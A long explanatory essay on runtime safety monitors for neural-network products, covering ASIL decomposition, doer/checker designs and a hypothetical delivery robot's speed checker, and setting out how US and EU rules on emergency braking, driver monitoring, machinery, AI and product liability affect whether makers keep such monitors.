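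Suppose a car must never steer out of its lane without a command, and the hazard is rated ASIL D. According to Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, engineers may split this requirement into D and QM, C and A, or B and B. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, and so on up to 4 for D, each pair adds up to 4.

If two ASIL B parts together meet an ASIL D requirement and the maker removes one, the other cannot meet it alone. Engineers write "ASIL B(D)" for a part whose B requirement comes from an ASIL D goal, as Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* explains. The letter in brackets helps prevent such a removal by showing anyone looking for a low-grade part to cut that an ASIL D argument depends on that part.

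The reasoning behind the split is that two independent parts rarely fail together. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, both fail with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

These probabilities are illustrative, not the standard's limits for ASIL B. The result also depends heavily on the parts failing independently. If 1% of each part's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, the chance of losing both becomes 100 times higher, about 10⁻⁶.

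Both parts inherit the original grade if they are not sufficiently independent, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). A maker who moves both parts onto one chip to save money may therefore have to develop both to ASIL D, which could cost more than the second chip.

### Doer and checker

The split into D and QM is attractive for neural networks, which are hard to certify. Koopman and Wagner (2016) wrote in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that certifying the algorithms behind high-level autonomy remained a significant challenge. They thought it more feasible to separate the most complex functions from simpler safety functions and apply existing software safety methods.

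In a doer and checker design, the network is the doer and proposes the product's next action. The checker is a much simpler program that passes the proposal on, changes it or blocks it. An early version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, credits to Sha (2001). Simplex adds a simple backup controller that takes over when the monitor detects danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup can do less than the network. It only has to keep the product safe or make it safe again, so a robot's backup could simply brake.

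According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), if the network and its checker are independent enough, engineers can treat the network as a component with no safety role and develop the checker to the safety grade the network would otherwise have needed. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of machine learning in cars, describes the same division under the name "safety cage", with the complex function at QM and the simple cage at a higher ASIL.

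Without the checker, a network developed only to QM would be performing a function that needs ASIL D, so the maker would have no safety case. Weakening the checker is also harder, because each change affects the part that is assigned the full ASIL D requirement.

The maker also has a commercial reason to keep the monitor. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes plans for a drone monitor standard, meant to let the FAA accept a monitor once and then allow the maker to improve the complex software behind it without recertifying the whole drone. If regulators agree, the monitor saves the maker money on every update to the network.

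### A speed and distance checker for the delivery robot

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built something close to what the delivery robot needs, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A neural network drives a small four-wheeled rover, with a top speed of about 3 metres per second, through a corridor. The network has no direct connection to the motors. It sends its commands to a separate set of programs, which includes the checker and controls the motors.

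The checker uses lidar readings, not the camera, and the software reduces those readings to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the checker limits the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. If the obstacle comes closer still, the checker stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

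The team threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the checker triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the speed the network requested. The checker slowed the rover whenever it got too close to the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision. These are individual runs on one 20-metre course, so they show that the design works but not how often it would fail.

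The delivery robot could have a similar checker on a small separate processor with its own distance sensor. The main computer would send each speed command to this processor, which alone would control the motors. If the robot reacts within t seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared, it can stop within a distance d as long as its speed v satisfies

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 71 centimetres to stop from its full speed of 1.5 metres per second. The checker limits the speed to 1.2 metres per second when the nearest obstacle is 50 centimetres away, and to 0.8 metres per second when it is 25 centimetres away.

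The calculation needs no neural network and takes no memory from the main computer. It also works whether or not the camera network recognises the obstacle as a person. If the maker left out the small processor, the motors would receive no commands.

### Keeping the checker independent

A monitor that depends on the component it monitors may fail with it. Part 9 of ISO 26262 addresses this problem in two clauses. One covers dependent failures, such as a power cut that stops both parts. The other sets criteria for parts with different safety grades to coexist in one product. Engineers call the underlying requirement freedom from interference, meaning that one part cannot corrupt the other or deprive it of resources.

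Nesti and colleagues ran the rover's network and checker on the same chip but separated them with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. Each side had its own processor cores and memory. The network could write its commands into one small shared area, which the checker could only read. More than 99% of messages made the round trip between the two sides in 10 microseconds or less, a negligible delay in a 100-millisecond cycle.

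The separation can take up much more of the computer than the check itself. In a second experiment, in which a motor balances an upright pendulum, Nesti and colleagues timed the monitor's calculations. The main two took at most 3.5 microseconds together and ran every 2 milliseconds, so they needed less than 0.2% of one core's time. But the team reserved one of the four cores and 256 MB of memory for the safety programs. That much memory would be half of what the delivery robot has free. The rover's safety programs needed two cores because they ran on Linux. The team has not yet measured the extra power use.

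Reserving time and memory prevents a larger camera network from gradually taking over the checker's share, and keeps the checker running under overload, whatever its criticality ranking. Xu and colleagues warn that caches and other features of modern chips make execution times vary widely, with rare but very long delays, so shrinking the reserve because it looks wasteful would be risky. Running the checker on a separate processor avoids most of this problem.

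Engineers can't assume that a separate core on a chip is independent of the main core. STMicroelectronics supplies self-tests for the small core of a chip that also has a larger main core. In its manual, the company assumes that the small core is independent and treats interference between the two as out of scope. A manufacturer that runs its monitor on the small core would have to justify that assumption.

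The network must also have no way to overrule the checker. Suppose the robot often stops beside harmless hedges, so an engineer lets the camera network send the checker a message that means "this is only a hedge". If the network then mistakes a person in a green coat for a hedge, the checker will let the robot drive on. The network is now safety-critical again and would need the strict grade that the design was meant to avoid. Engineers can test a design by considering whether a network built to cause a collision, using full knowledge of that design, could succeed. If it could, the network does not belong at QM.

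### Refusing to start

An interlock prevents a product from operating until some condition holds. On the delivery robot, it could be a relay that cuts power to the motors unless the checker keeps sending a signal. If the checker is missing, has crashed or has lost power, the relay stays open and the robot doesn't start.

The signal has to show that the checker works, not only that its processor has power, because a simple timer could keep sending "alive" messages after the rest of the program crashed. A better start-up test would give the checker a false sensor reading of an obstacle 10 centimetres ahead, request full speed, and close the relay only if the checker refuses. This would also catch an update that raised the stopping threshold too far.

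A sudden loss of power while the robot is driving could leave it on a tram crossing. The maker might therefore let it roll slowly to the kerb if the checker fails during a journey, but prevent it from starting another.

An interlock also makes a missing check visible to customers, because the robot won't start. A shop owner will call the maker at once, which gives the maker a reason to repair the checker but also a reason to remove the interlock. The maker can remove it if it controls the software on both processors, so an interlock protects better against crashes, overload and careless updates than against a deliberate decision by the company to drop the check.

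### Safety Nets for aircraft

For some tasks, engineers can check a network's answer to every input in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of situations. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB.

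The team at the German Aerospace Center trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. They then ran the networks on every situation in the tables. Wherever a network gave the wrong advice, they stored the correct advice in a much smaller lookup table.

In use, a check module first looks for the current situation in this lookup table. It returns the stored advice if there is an entry and uses the network's output if there isn't. The combination therefore gives the right answer for every situation in the original table, however poor the network is, although a worse network needs a larger lookup table.

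| | Turning advice | Climbing and descending advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

In the paper, "coverage" means the share of correct answers, not diagnostic coverage, which concerns hardware faults. Without the lookup tables, the networks would give wrong advice in about 7,500 of the turning situations and more than 800,000 of the others.

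The timing comes from a powerful desktop computer. A flight computer 1,000 times slower would still take less than 50 milliseconds, and ACAS X updates its advice only about once a second.

Without the lookup table, the system would still give advice, usually correctly. But the maker would lose the proof of correctness, which Christensen and colleagues use to meet the European aviation regulator's proposed objectives for certifying AI. Removing the table is still considerably tempting, because it takes up 99.4% of the memory in the climbing system. The team estimates that a more compact format would shrink the whole system from 223 MiB to about 20 MiB, which would make removing the table much less tempting.

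The guarantee covers only the exact situations in the table. Real aircraft fly between these points, so the software rounds each measurement to the nearest one, whose advice may not be the best for the aircraft's real position. The full ACAS X systems also have many more situations, up to about 1.2 billion for each part of the table, and would need far more memory than these simplified versions.

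The method can't work for the delivery robot's camera. Even for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. The method could work for a network that steers by three distances, like the rover's, because 100 steps per distance give only a million combinations. But a complete table of two-byte commands for those combinations would take only 2 MB, so the maker might as well use the table instead of the network.

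### Self-tests in household appliances

Even cheap products such as washing machines and ovens can carry mandatory checks. Most household appliances fall under Class B of the standard IEC 60730, and appliances sold in Europe have had to comply since 2007, according to Hitex's *IEC 60335 Class B Libraries*. Class B covers control functions that keep the appliance from operating unsafely. Microchip's *Background Information* places functions with no safety role in Class A and those that prevent special hazards, such as explosions, in Class C.

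A Class B controller has to test itself for the following faults, which Microchip lists for its own chips.

| Part of the controller | Fault to detect |
|---|---|
| Registers (the processor's smallest, fastest memory) | Stuck values |
| Program counter, which holds the place in the program | Stuck counter |
| Interrupts, which make the processor switch tasks | None, or too many |
| Clock | Failure or wrong speed |
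| Program memory | Any single wrong bit |
| Working memory | Stuck or short-circuited cells |

Many of these tests continue while the appliance is in use. Renesas, for example, intends its test routines to run after a restart and during normal operation.

The tests can run on a single processor. *PSoC 1*, an application note for a family of small control chips, describes using two processors as more expensive and reports that appliance makers were moving to one processor with periodic self-tests. The tests mainly require program memory, processor time and certification work. Chipmakers reduce the engineering work by supplying ready-made test software, which Microchip offers even for its tinyAVR chips, whose program memory is only a few kilobytes.

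Software tests can also find a large share of hardware faults. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, confirmed that a test library from STMicroelectronics achieves 90% diagnostic coverage for the processor cores and working memory and 99% for program memory. The certificate applies to IEC 61508, the general safety standard, not to IEC 60730.

Such tests suit small processors best. A controller that tests 64 bytes of working memory every 10 milliseconds would test 2 KB in about a third of a second, but at the same rate the delivery robot's 4 GB would take more than a week. A faster computer could test larger blocks, but the robot's maker would find it easier to run these tests on the checker's small processor.

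Appliance makers can't save money by leaving the tests out, because their competitors need them too. But like lockstep, the tests detect only broken hardware, so they wouldn't detect an error if an oven's camera network misclassified a plastic tray as a pizza.

### Too cautious, or missing too much

The delivery robot's stopping rule treats obstacles as stationary. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 1.3 metres while the robot reacts and brakes, so the robot needs about 2 metres of clear space to drive at full speed. With someone one metre away, it would have to slow to 0.8 metres per second in case they are walking towards it. On a busy pavement, it would have to drive slowly most of the time.

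The maker could give the checker software that predicts where people will walk, but the checker would then be more complex and harder to develop to a strict grade. The maker could also accept smaller margins, as Nesti and colleagues did at the sides of the rover, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger side zones would have caused many unnecessary stops.

A simple checker can also miss hazards. The robot's distance sensor points forward and wouldn't detect the drop at a kerb. In a car, the checker may need to know where other vehicles and people are, and if it gets this information from the camera network, it will miss whatever the network misses. *Verifiable Safety*, a University of Illinois paper, traces fatal collisions of automated vehicles to failures to detect that an obstacle exists. It says designers of these vehicles have not yet managed to separate safety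 from the rest of the driving task.

MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, proposes a way to give the checker more information without making it as complex as the network. The main controller analyses the scene and proposes an action, and a small certifier checks that analysis. The design relies on the fact that checking a solution often takes much less computation than finding one. It would work well for confirming that lidar points lie where the controller reported a car. Confirming that a road is empty seems harder, because the certifier would need reliable evidence that nothing is there.

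Even a perfect collision checker leaves many of an AI model's decisions unchecked. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, a forum post, argues that current safeguards stop robots from bumping into people but don't check the model's decisions. A kitchen robot could pour bleach into a glass without bumping into anyone. The post is right that speed and distance limits cover only some of the ways a robot can cause harm, but it goes too far in calling collisions a solved problem, since delivery robots and cars still have to detect people reliably.

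### Shared causes and the price of separate hardware

Two parts can share a weakness even if they run on separate chips. Mud could cover both the camera and the distance sensor, or a bug in a software library could crash both processors. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power, where the main concern about shared failures is software faults common to identical copies. The established defence is to use different designs, because a copy of a program repeats its mistakes. But a second design costs more than a second copy because it needs its own engineers, tests and updates.

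Separate hardware also takes up space and uses power. Nesti and colleagues chose a single chip partly because separate computers are poorly suited to small autonomous machines. NVIDIA's Halos safety software can run on the same computer as the AI that interprets the images or on a separate one. A separate computer leaves more processor time for the safety software, but the maker has to buy it. With a single chip, the maker saves on parts but needs people who can configure the hypervisor and show that the separation works.

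Suppose the delivery robot's checker costs $8, including the sensor. In the earlier example, a company with a million robots gained $2 million by leaving out a monitor at that price, after paying for the extra accidents. If the motors depend on the checker, removing it might require $3 million of redesign and reassessment, and the company would lose $1 million overall. When the company designs its next robot from scratch, it can leave the checker out without that $3 million expense and gain the $2 million.

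## Rules for cars, machines and consumer devices

Connecting the motors to the checker protects only the robots already designed that way. A rule can also cover the next model, but its force depends on what the maker loses by leaving the monitor out. In the earlier fictional example, the company gains $2 million by omitting an $8 monitor from a million robots and earns $50 on each robot it sells. The table applies those figures to four possible consequences.

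| What the maker loses | Example | When omitting the monitor stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | Distraction warnings in EU cars | At once, because the company would give up $50 million to gain $2 million |
| Rating points | Driver monitoring in European car ratings | If the lower rating costs it 40,000 sales |
| Damages in court | EU product liability law | If each accident costs it more than $4 million |
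| Nothing | Guard model on a phone | Never |

The strictest consequence applies mainly to cars, and even there the rules rarely specify how good a monitor has to be.

### Emergency braking in the United States

In 2021 the US Congress told regulators to require automatic emergency braking in every new passenger vehicle. NHTSA issued the standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. When a person is driving, emergency braking is a form of runtime oversight, since it detects an impending collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. The standard adds a second layer by requiring the car to check its own braking system.

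NHTSA (2024) sets out the details in a November revision. The brakes must respond to a vehicle ahead at speeds from 10 to 145 km/h, and to a pedestrian at up to 73 km/h. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the target. Two further tests check that it doesn't brake unnecessarily. The car must light a warning lamp if it detects a malfunction, including a blocked sensor, that leaves it below the standard.

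The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, complained that the standard never defines a malfunction. Toyota understood the standard to mean that each maker decides what to monitor and what counts as a malfunction. NHTSA confirmed that reading and added that a car need not detect every condition that could weaken its braking. When it does detect one, it may reduce the emergency braking or switch it off, as long as the lamp comes on.

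The standard therefore requires a monitor but, unlike the hardware targets in ISO 26262, sets no minimum for what it must catch. NHTSA wrote that its tests of such lamps typically use an obvious failure, such as disconnecting the system's power. A monitor that detects when a camera has shifted by two degrees would probably pass that test, but so would a cheaper one that detects only when the camera has lost power, even though a shifted camera may misjudge where a pedestrian is standing.

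The track tests catch some mistakes by a camera network, because a car that fails to detect the dummy will hit it. But the tests don't take place in rain, fog or smoke, so they wouldn't have exposed the weakness that NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's visibility monitor. They also don't require a second system to check the network, so a maker can meet the braking requirement with one network that passes every test alone.

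### Why one failed run matters

Carmakers also objected to the requirement that a car avoid the target in every run. They proposed alternatives, such as passing five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused, arguing that older brake tests allow several attempts because human test drivers vary in how hard they press the pedal. The new tests use the car's own braking or a robot on the pedal, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

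The choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose a car hits the pedestrian dummy in one run out of ten, independently each time. It has a 97% chance of avoiding the dummy in at least five runs out of seven, which is enough to pass under the carmakers' rule. If NHTSA ran 20 different tests, the car would have a 59% chance of passing them all under that rule, but only 12% with a single run of each. To have a 95% chance with single runs, it would need to avoid the target about 99.7% of the time.

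A maker could reach that figure by making the car brake earlier and more readily, which may cause more false alarms. The carmakers raised this objection and asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA replied in 2024 that they had given no compelling evidence that false alarms would increase. But there are only two false-alarm tests, and a car could pass both and still brake for shadows on an ordinary road.

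Cost seems to have been a weaker objection. One car in NHTSA's 2023 tests avoided hitting the vehicle ahead in all but some runs of the hardest scenario. It sold for less than the market average, which suggests that a maker can get close to the standard without expensive new hardware.

### The missing off switch

FMVSS 127 also forbids a control whose only purpose is to turn off emergency braking, with an exception for law enforcement. A driver may still select a mode, such as towing, that turns it off as a side effect. The UN regulation that applies in Europe permits an off switch, and carmakers wanted the same in the United States for racetracks, parades and off-road driving.

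Volkswagen supported the request with data from more than 30,000 European cars. Drivers switched off automatic braking more than ten times in 0.2% of the cars, and on fewer than 0.005% of 12 million trips. That is under 600 trips, so at most about 2% of the cars ever had it off, even if each trip involved a different car.

Volkswagen's figure is hard to reconcile with the British survey in which 21.3% of drivers said they disable emergency braking. Some may have confused it with lane or speed warnings, which also annoy drivers. Volkswagen measured what drivers did instead of asking them, so its figure is better evidence for its own cars, but the company had an interest in showing that an off switch is harmless. If drivers of other brands behave the same way, the switch reduces protection far less than the survey results would imply.

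NHTSA rejected the request because American roads and driving habits differ from Europe's. It could also have argued that not having the switch would affect few drivers if hardly anyone uses it.

### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031 for large carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The public has 60 days to comment after official publication, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

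NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency had been more optimistic in 2024, partly because the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year. The two results are consistent because stopping behind a parked car at 70 km/h is easier than stopping at 100 km/h or detecting a pedestrian in the dark.

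Carmakers had pressed for changes from the start. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the 2024 decision "disastrous" and said it would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The alliance sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month, after the new administration ordered a review of recent rules.

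Safety groups see no need for the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) points out that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of emergency braking. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking, while giving makers of ordinary cars more time to meet the braking rule.

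That comparison is only partly fair, because a self-driving car may have far more sensors and computing power than a cheap family car, so it may brake well in conditions where the family car can't. The 90% figure is also inconclusive, because most of those systems were never designed to pass the new tests.

Harris and colleagues report that NHTSA estimated the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. At 360 lives a year, a two-year delay would mean 720 more deaths, though the number will be lower if carmakers keep improving their systems anyway.

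The proposal would strengthen the monitor in one way, by adding procedures to verify that a car can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. NHTSA had declined to put such procedures into the standard in 2024. However, the delay would apply to the malfunction warning as well as to the braking. The difficulties NHTSA cites concern high speeds and darkness, which don't affect a warning lamp for a failed sensor, so NHTSA could have kept the 2029 deadline for the lamp alone.

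### What carmakers did without a mandate

Carmakers installed emergency braking in cars sold in the United States without waiting for the law to require it. In 2016, 20 of them promised to put it in at least 95% of their vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, brokered the promise with NHTSA. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the carmakers have now met the last target, for heavier pickups and vans.

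This counts against the argument that makers will leave out any safety feature the law doesn't require. But the promise required little. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a test at 25 mph, so the car could still hit the vehicle ahead at 15 mph. When NHTSA tested newer cars for the mandatory standard, the carmakers' association objected that makers had designed those cars only to meet the 2016 promise.

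Ratings then pushed many makers further. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later added night-time tests. In 2024 it replaced its original test with one run at higher speeds that includes a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. IIHS says that many current models perform far better than the promise required, and that most systems now detect pedestrians partly because of its pedestrian tests.

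Emergency braking responds unusually well to pressure from buyers and testers, because buyers can find it on the specification sheet and testers can see whether the car hits the dummy. A monitor that checks the camera network inside the braking system isn't listed on specification sheets, and it doesn't affect the test result as long as the network works. Makers could therefore earn top marks for braking without including the monitor.

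### The same car with and without airbags

Leaving out a safety feature can quickly become a commercial problem when the omission is visible, as crash tests of cars sold in India showed. In January 2014 Global NCAP, a charity that promotes independent crash tests, published results for five small cars sold there without airbags. All five scored zero stars for adult protection. One was the Volkswagen Polo, whose European version, with airbags, had earned five stars in 2009.

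Volkswagen withdrew the version without airbags in response to the published test result. A Polo with two front airbags then scored four stars in the Indian tests. India made front airbags compulsory only later.

Because the model was largely the same in both markets, the comparison is unusually clear evidence that a maker will fit safety equipment in one market and leave it out in another. It doesn't show how makers treat monitors, because airbags protect the buyer and anyone can tell whether a car has them, while the delivery robot's monitor is invisible and protects mostly pedestrians. A crash test would therefore be much less likely to embarrass the robot's maker.

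### Driver monitoring in the European Union

In the EU, an authority must approve a car model before the maker can sell it. The General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, lists what the car needs for approval. ETSC's *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026) names emergency braking, lane keeping, speed assistance, a data recorder and warnings for drowsy or distracted drivers. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, is a non-profit group that campaigns for safer roads.

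The warnings make driver monitoring one of the few kinds of runtime oversight that carmakers must legally include in new European cars. The regulation's measures would together save more than 25,000 lives by 2038, according to its impact assessment. That figure covers far more than the monitors, so it doesn't show how many lives the drowsiness or distraction warning would save by itself.

In 2025 John Elkann, the chairman of Stellantis, and Luca de Meo, then chief executive of Renault, campaigned for a new class of small city cars, modelled on Japan's "kei cars". According to The Star's *Stellantis, Renault urge EU to ease rules amid China EV threat*, a Reuters report, they wanted fewer mandatory safety features, and the requirements they targeted include sensors that detect whether a driver is falling asleep.

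The same report cites one unnamed source's estimate that EU rules add €850 to €1,400 to the cost of a car. The estimate covers both safety and pollution rules and includes side airbags and stronger bodies for crash tests, so the drowsiness sensor probably accounts for only a small part of it.

The rules also do little to explain why Chinese rivals are cheaper. A Renault 5 cost almost €5,000 more than a similarly equipped BYD Dolphin Surf, but both cars must meet EU rules. Even if Renault alone saved the full €1,400, that would close less than a third of the gap.

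Renault's next chief executive, François Provost, makes a narrower request in Autocar's *Renault could cut prices of 4, 5, Twingo*. He wants 10 to 15 years without new rules, but doesn't ask to remove existing ones. He counts 107 new rules planned for cars by 2030 and complains that his engineers have to rework each model every year to comply. If they could work on costs instead, he says, Renault would look to cut prices by up to 15%.

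His complaint fits the argument that most of the cost of functional safety is engineering work rather than parts. It also makes pausing new requirements more logical than removing existing ones, because a drowsiness sensor that Renault has already designed into the Twingo costs little to keep, while a new requirement means redesigning the car. Still, the promised price cut is a target Provost set while lobbying, and he didn't say how much of it depends on the pause.

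### The small electric car class

In December 2025, the European Commission gave the carmakers part of what they wanted by proposing a class called M1E for fully electric cars up to 4.2 metres long. ETSC (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the class within the existing passenger car category, because the cars must then meet all current safety rules. A maker therefore could not use the new class to drop its distraction warning.

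The dispute is about future rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification of technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles* says the Commission "will endeavour to freeze new requirements for 10 years" for these cars. The proposed law creates the definition that the Commission would use when it writes those rules. The freeze is therefore a stated intention that a later Commission could abandon.

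The Commission's case is based on price and competition. Europe lacks small, affordable electric cars, and industry representatives say that complying with new laws accounts for up to 25% of research and development costs in some cases. Provost also argues on safety grounds that when new cars cost too much, people keep their old ones, which are 12.5 years old on average and lack modern protection.

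ETSC replies that the freeze would create two levels of safety. Small cars are at a disadvantage in collisions with heavy ones, and people drive them mostly in cities, where about 70% of the people killed in traffic are pedestrians, cyclists or riders of mopeds and motorcycles. The 4.2-metre limit also covers popular models such as the Peugeot e-208. ETSC criticises the Commission for skipping a detailed impact assessment and for relying on a list of requests from the carmakers' association.

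The important date for runtime oversight is 2027, when the EU is due to review the General Safety Regulation. ETSC wants the review to strengthen distraction monitoring and add rules for touchscreens. The current requirement covers only long periods of looking away. Under the freeze, small cars could keep meeting only that requirement until 2036, even if much better monitors become standard in larger cars.

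The freeze could save or lose lives, depending on how many extra people it persuades to replace an old car. Suppose replacing one with a small electric car cuts serious crashes by 30% under today's rules, and the next ten years of rules would raise that to 35%. A car built to today's rules would prevent six-sevenths as many crashes as one built to the later rules, so the freeze would have to increase sales by about 17% to prevent as many crashes overall. If future rules would add only one percentage point, an increase of about 3% would be enough.

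Those percentages are invented, but an impact assessment would need to measure the real ones. The extra sales count in full only when the buyer gives up an old car. Someone who would otherwise have bought a larger new car gains no protection from the freeze and may lose some.

Before the proposal, ETSC (2025) and two other groups said they could support a well-defined class of small cars if it respected existing safety rules. ETSC has since suggested limits of 1.5 tonnes and 120 km/h, which would save makers money on the car itself. It would also prefer subsidies and cheaper parking for small cars that meet every current and future rule.

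Three committees of the European Parliament approved the draft on 4 November 2026 by 105 votes to 39, with 21 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026), the full Parliament was due to vote in December on its position for negotiations with EU governments. The committees want to limit the class to cars made in the EU. Unlike a general relaxation of the rules, this would give European makers an advantage over imports.

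The committees also added safety requirements for cars and vans, including a monitoring system that detects a child left in a parked car and door handles that work mechanically in an emergency. The same text creates a vehicle class meant to be spared new requirements.

### Speed limiters and the timing of new rules

The same package would remove a control from some electric vans. Vehicles above 3.5 tonnes need a device that limits them to 90 km/h, a very simple form of runtime oversight. A heavy battery can push an electric van over that weight even when the diesel version stays under it, so the Commission proposed to exempt electric vans of up to 4.25 tonnes.

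ETSC objects that a heavier van hits with more force, whatever powers it. The exemption is fair to van makers, who would otherwise have to sell a slower van because it is electric, but it doesn't remove the danger from the extra weight. The EESC, an EU advisory committee, asked in its opinion *Exemption for N2 electric vehicles from speed-limiter requirements* (2026) for the exemption to remain conditional on a later evaluation. Parliament's committees also backed periodic evaluation. An evaluation could at least show whether the vans crash more often, provided someone records their speeds.

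Makers can also avoid a new rule through timing. The European carmakers' association asked for new requirements to apply only to new models, so that existing ones would not need a redesign. Existing models currently get about two extra years to comply, in most cases. If they were permanently exempt, a maker could get a car approved just before a stricter monitoring rule took effect and then sell it unchanged for years.

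Euro NCAP, the programme that awards European cars their safety stars, tested an unusually large number of cars in 2025, just before its stricter tests began in 2026. ETSC sees this as a warning. Some makers may have had new models ready. But if ratings can influence when a maker has its car tested, a deadline that decides whether the car may be sold should have at least as much influence.

Euro NCAP gives points for driver monitoring, and its 2026 tests give it more weight. A carmaker can lose those points and still sell the car, so the rating encourages driver monitoring only if buyers care about stars. Governments can strengthen that incentive. Sweden, for example, wants more than 90% of new cars to reach a set Euro NCAP rating by 2030.

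### Machines and AI under EU law

The delivery robot isn't a car, so none of these rules protects its monitor. In the EU it would probably count as machinery. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires makers to assess a machine's risks and design its control system so that faults don't create danger. For mobile machines that drive themselves, it calls for a supervisory function, where relevant, that lets a person remotely receive information and stop the machine.

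The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", so their maker can't declare them safe itself. It's less clear whether this covers a network whose parameters stay fixed after the sale. If it doesn't, a maker could avoid the outside assessment by not letting the robot learn after the sale. The question wouldn't arise for the simple speed and distance checker described earlier, because it contains no neural network.

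The regulation also makes it easier to trace oversight removed through a software update. For five years, makers must keep a record of the versions of safety software installed after the sale, and authorities can ask to see it. If the robot's maker raised the braking threshold in an update, an investigator could find out when. The record wouldn't stop the update, but an engineer may hesitate to make a change that an authority can later date.

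The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product, and the system either performs a safety function or is itself the product. The maker of a high-risk system must design it to keep logs automatically and to let people oversee it, interpret its output and stop it. The Act originally applied these requirements to AI in such products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

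Human oversight in this sense is different from a monitor. A remote operator with a stop button might satisfy the requirement, although one person watching 50 robots would rarely press it in time. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be robust against errors. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve this, but leaves the choice of method to the maker.

These parts of the AI Act largely don't apply to cars. The EU intends to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so if carmakers have to meet them, it will be through vehicle approval.

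### Damages after an accident

Liability law applies only after someone has been hurt, but it can cover a product that no specific safety rule does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and keeps makers liable for defects that their own updates cause. If a maker's update weakens the robot's monitor, the maker could therefore be liable for a crash that follows, even if the robot was safe when it left the factory.

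The directive also makes cases easier to prove. An injured pedestrian who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult.

In the example with the $8 monitor, each accident cost the company $3 million, and the monitor became worthwhile above $4 million. The new law would lead the company to add the monitor only if easier proof raised the company's expected costs by more than a third. Even then, the company would not add it if it expected to go bankrupt first.

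The directive also doesn't treat a product as defective just because it lacks a monitor. The court asks whether the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and if no competing robot has a monitor either, the company can argue that nobody expected one.

### Phones, toys and home robots

A phone's chatbot doesn't control a machine or car, so the rules for those don't apply to it. Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required consumer products to be safe and their makers to analyse the risks. A maker who removed a guard model would have to consider whether the phone was still safe, but the regulation doesn't mention guard models or set a minimum score for them.

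Home robots fall between the two groups. The Machinery Regulation excludes many electrical household appliances because other EU laws cover them, and those laws focus on dangers such as electric shock and fire. The appliance standards do require the self-tests for broken hardware described earlier. But a cleaning robot could meet all of these standards without anything checking whether its camera network has mistaken a sleeping cat for a cushion.

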